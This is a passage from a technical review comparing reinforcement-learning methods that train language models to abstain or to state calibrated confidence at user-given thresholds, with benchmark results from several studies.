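The penalty for a wrong answer is 81 times as large at a threshold of 90% as at 10% when b = 0, but only nine times as large when b = 1. RLEC starts with b = 0 so that the model learns to respond to the thresholds, then steadily raises b to 1 to make later training more stable. It also samples thresholds between 0 and 90%, which caps the penalty at 9.

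### How closely RLEC follows the threshold

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary documents missing. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy when answering from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly adjusts to the stated threshold, but its accuracy at the 90% threshold is still about nine points too low.

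The model also responds to small changes in the threshold. On two years of AIME problems, He et al. raised the threshold one percentage point at a time and averaged results over 1,024 replies per problem at each setting. The abstention rate rose fairly smoothly, and wrong answers declined much faster than correct ones. The trend continued up to a threshold of 95%, beyond the range used in training.

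The method works much less well on obscure facts. The smaller model got under 5% of SimpleQA Verified right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was on average 38 points below the stated threshold, t. He and colleagues also calculate a score that gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, averaged over ten thresholds. Both models score below zero on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

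This average score is a weak test of whether a model follows the threshold, as the smaller model's results show:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Follows the stated threshold | Average score | Accuracy if it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.167 | 58.2% |
| b fixed at 0 | Yes, but unsteadily | 0.222 | 57.0% |
| b fixed at 0.5 | Yes, late in training | 0.222 | 57.2% |
| b fixed at 1 | Hardly at all | 0.198 | 58.3% |
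| RLEC, b rising from 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.214 | 57.4% |

With b fixed at 1, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, yet it achieved two-thirds of RLEC's gain over correctness-only training. A model can gain that much by applying a single middling threshold to every user. If a model's chances of being right and users' thresholds were both spread evenly from 0 to 100%, following every threshold perfectly would score 0.167, and always using 50% would score 0.125. The abstention rates at different thresholds are therefore much better evidence for RLEC than its average score.

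The rising schedule for b doesn't have a clear advantage either. Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 scored slightly higher. He et al. prefer the schedule because it preserves a little more accuracy when the model has to answer, but they trained each version only once, and the differences are under half a percentage point.

### Whether RLEC explains the earlier failures

The explanation fits the failure of Wu et al.'s method well. He et al. reran that method on their own data, and its abstention rates at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% stayed almost identical to one another throughout training. Putting group normalization back into RLEC had the same effect. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 replies, which should produce more groups with all three outcomes, didn't fix Wu et al.'s method.

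The original run may also have been too short. Wu and colleagues report results up to step 60, while RLEC took about 590 steps, and its abstention at the 90% threshold separated from abstention at the other thresholds only around the middle of training. But the rerun shows that more training alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

Normalization can't explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because their training algorithm omitted it. Their payoffs also matched RLEC's with b = 0, the setting at which RLEC learned to distinguish thresholds relatively early, so by this account their model should have responded much more strongly than it did. The run with b fixed at 1 also had no normalization and hardly responded. Removing normalization therefore seems necessary for a strong response but not sufficient.

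Other differences could account for the gap. Mohamadi and colleagues trained for at most 150 steps. Their prompt gave the points for each outcome, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 91%, whereas RLEC's prompt states the threshold. Their model could already solve nearly nine in ten of its problems, so abstaining was right on few of them. RLEC's HotpotQA questions with missing documents provide many clear cases for abstaining. Neither group tested these explanations separately. A lack of capacity looks less likely to be the cause, because both models have about 4 billion parameters.

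A model trained this way might also learn to respond to one particular wording. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer when a stored estimate of its accuracy met a stated threshold, either 50% or 90%, and to decline otherwise. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training and where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds instead of two largely produced the correct order, with more answers at lower thresholds. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions that the two-threshold model answered at a threshold of 75% rose from 1% to over 90%.

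That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so RLEC may be more robust, especially since it trains on thresholds across the whole range. But He et al. tested RLEC with the same instruction they had used in training, so their results don't show whether it is.

### Applying the cut-off afterwards

After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues had the model state a confidence with each answer and applied the threshold outside the model, so the same reply can serve users with different thresholds. If the model gives an answer with 80% confidence, a user with a threshold of 50% sees the answer and a user with a threshold of 90% sees "I don't know". Raising the threshold never reveals an answer that was hidden at a lower one, so the reversals that Moon found can't occur.

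They tried two rewards for the stated confidence. One weights all thresholds equally and is the same as RLCR's. The other gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, for users who want every guess and users who want near certainty. This weighting leads to a logarithmic score with limits on the confidence. The reward also includes enough credit for a correct answer that the model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

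They also tried PPO's value network as a source of confidence, so that the model didn't have to write a number.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The second column compares the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers every problem.

| Source of confidence | Improvement in right-to-wrong ratio | AUROC | Accuracy without abstaining |
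|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only training, then asked | 1.1 times | 0.79 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5, asked | 1.2 times | 0.71 | 68.0% |
| Trained, equal weights | 2.2 times | 0.90 | 39.5% |
| Trained, extremes weighted more | 3.0 times | 0.85 | 36.4% |
| Value network | 3.3 times | 0.88 | 38.7% |

All three trained sources filtered out wrong answers much better than correctness-only training did, and none of them reduced accuracy. A user who wants every question answered therefore loses no accuracy, whereas the threshold-in-prompt model declined to answer too often even for that user. GPT-5 was not specially trained for this task and is no longer a leading model, so its row is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

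The cut-off can also apply to parts of a reply. Wu and colleagues had the model divide its solution into steps and state its confidence in each, so that doubtful steps could be highlighted for the user. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them allows the model to be overconfident in every step and still have a low overall confidence, because ten steps at 80% each give a product of only 11%. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, the overall confidence can be low only when the model gives at least one step a low number. Training with the lowest confidence gave an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

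A cut-off can work without training the model, although it needs questions with known answers. Moon asked each of the twelve open models whether its own answer was correct and read the probability it gave to "True". Moon then adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers. A cut-off of 50% kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. A cut-off of 90% kept 4%, and 89% of those were right.

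The adjustment doesn't always transfer to new questions. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions cover less familiar facts. At a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had refused every question.

### Confidence training where abstention training collapsed

Che and colleagues tested confidence training on the same mix of easy and hard factual questions that had made their models trained to abstain refuse nearly every question. When the model was used, an answer counted as given only if its confidence was above the threshold.

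Over three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of Qwen2.5-7B ended with coverage of 98%, accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05.

The confidence in these runs came from a linear probe, a simple formula trained to make one prediction, and was not a number the model wrote. The probe calculated it from the model's internal state after the model read the question. The smaller model's coverage started at 47% on questions it got right more than 90% of the time, so the probe was withholding over half of the answers it should have let through. Che and colleagues say the probe, not the training method, was the main limit at this size.

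The runs are good evidence that a model can learn how accurate it is while continuing to answer questions. They don't show that it can write a reliable numerical estimate of that accuracy in its reply, which is what a user of an ordinary chat assistant would see.

### A matched comparison on mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on MATH with RLCR's reward and, for each penalty λ, withheld answers whose stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). They compared the results with those of the model trained to abstain at that penalty.

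The scores below are points per 100 problems. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points. The last column shows the scores if the model trained at λ = 1 serves every user without adjusting.

| λ | Cut-off | RLCR correct | RLCR wrong | RLCR score | Matching model's score | λ = 1 model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 80 | 81 | 81 |
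| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 69 | 74 | 75 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 17 | 35 | 25 |

Trained abstention outperforms abstention based on stated confidence at every penalty above zero, by a small margin at low penalties and a large one at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the two methods would make the same decisions if the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. They suggest that training the decision directly uses a model's limited capacity better than training it to estimate a probability first.

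Some of the gap comes from badly placed cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 83% to 91% reduces RLCR's coverage from about 87% to 45%, so around 41% of its replies had a stated confidence in that range. About 92% of those replies were correct, which is good enough even at λ = 10. Leaving the cut-off at 83% would have raised RLCR's score at λ = 10 from 17 to about 23. Answers with a stated confidence between 50% and 67% were right about 80% of the time, and keeping them at λ = 2 would have raised the score from 69 to about 72. A trainer could correct the cut-offs using labelled questions.

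Coarse confidence scores probably make this worse. He et al. found that their own RLCR model only stated confidence to one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9. All cut-offs between two neighbouring values therefore withhold the same answers, while moving the cut-off just past one of those values can withhold many more. RLCR's reward also gives little weight to the difference between 90% and 99%, so its weakness at λ = 10 isn't surprising.

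Better cut-offs wouldn't close the whole gap. Having five specialized models doesn't fully explain it, because the λ = 1 model alone beats RLCR at every nonzero penalty without adapting to the penalty. On problems this easy for the model, one mild threshold gets most of the benefit, though at λ = 10 the specialist is still ten points better.

### Why the two findings differ

The experiments of Che and colleagues favour confidence training, while those of Mohamadi and colleagues favour trained abstention, probably mainly because the questions differed in difficulty. Che and colleagues chose a mix on which answering everything lost points on average, which is one of the conditions for collapse. The MATH model was right 88% of the time, so answering everything still gained points at penalties up to 5. Collapse was therefore unlikely, and the experiment couldn't show confidence training's main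 advantage, which is avoiding it.

The methods also differed. The factual-question model had to decide in its first token whether to answer, while the MATH model could decide after working on the problem. One study took the model's confidence from a probe, and the other from a number the model wrote. Che and colleagues also gave correct answers twice the weight that RLCR does. Neither group ran its comparison on the other's kind of question, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

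The two findings are compatible. If the penalty for a wrong answer is known in advance and the model is accurate enough to keep answering, training it to abstain at that penalty seems to give better decisions. If answering would lose points on average, or users' thresholds vary widely, training it to report its confidence is less risky.

A third comparison, between RLEC and RLCR, gave mixed results. He and colleagues applied cut-offs to an RLCR model and scored it over the same ten thresholds. RLCR scored higher with Qwen3-4B (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC scored higher with the 30B model (0.261 against 0.236). When each benchmark counts equally, nearly all of RLEC's lead with the 30B model comes from SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, where both methods score below zero. RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the other six benchmarks.

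He and colleagues also report that the smaller RLEC model fell short of the stated threshold by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.090 for RLCR. That comparison is misleading because it assigns zero accuracy to a model that declines every question. RLCR would get exactly 0.090 if it met the first nine thresholds and answered nothing at 90%, which is probably what happened.

At the same coverage, the two 30B models made about equally many errors. So they seem to be about equally good at separating likely right answers from likely wrong ones, and to differ mainly in how many answers they withhold at a given threshold. RLEC can be more selective, but RLCR needs only one reply for all users and shows them the number used to decide whether to answer.

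### Confidence and commitment

A cut-off is useful only if the reported confidence reflects the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran et al., 2026) casts doubt on this. According to Che and colleagues' summary, it found that models' stated confidence tracks how committed they are to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. For example, a model that had learned a false birthday from a popular website might give it every time with high confidence. A cut-off high enough to remove that error would also remove many correct answers.

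Che and colleagues reply that their reward scores confidence against whether the answer was right, so the model loses points for committing to a wrong answer. But they acknowledge that their experiments do not refute the objection for stated confidence. Their probe reads the model's state before it has written any answer.

The results of Wu and colleagues are more relevant because their model did state its confidence. Training on mathematics raised the AUROC of the stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.72 to 0.90 on BeyondAIME. On SimpleQA, which was unlike anything in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Scoring confidence against outcomes evidently helps, but at an AUROC of 0.70, many wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones.

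Training a model to abstain may not avoid the problem. According to Moon, the earlier paper by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that confidence causes the decision to abstain in one model. If that confidence mostly reflects commitment to an answer, the model will also answer when it is committed to a wrong one, whether or not it states its confidence as a number.
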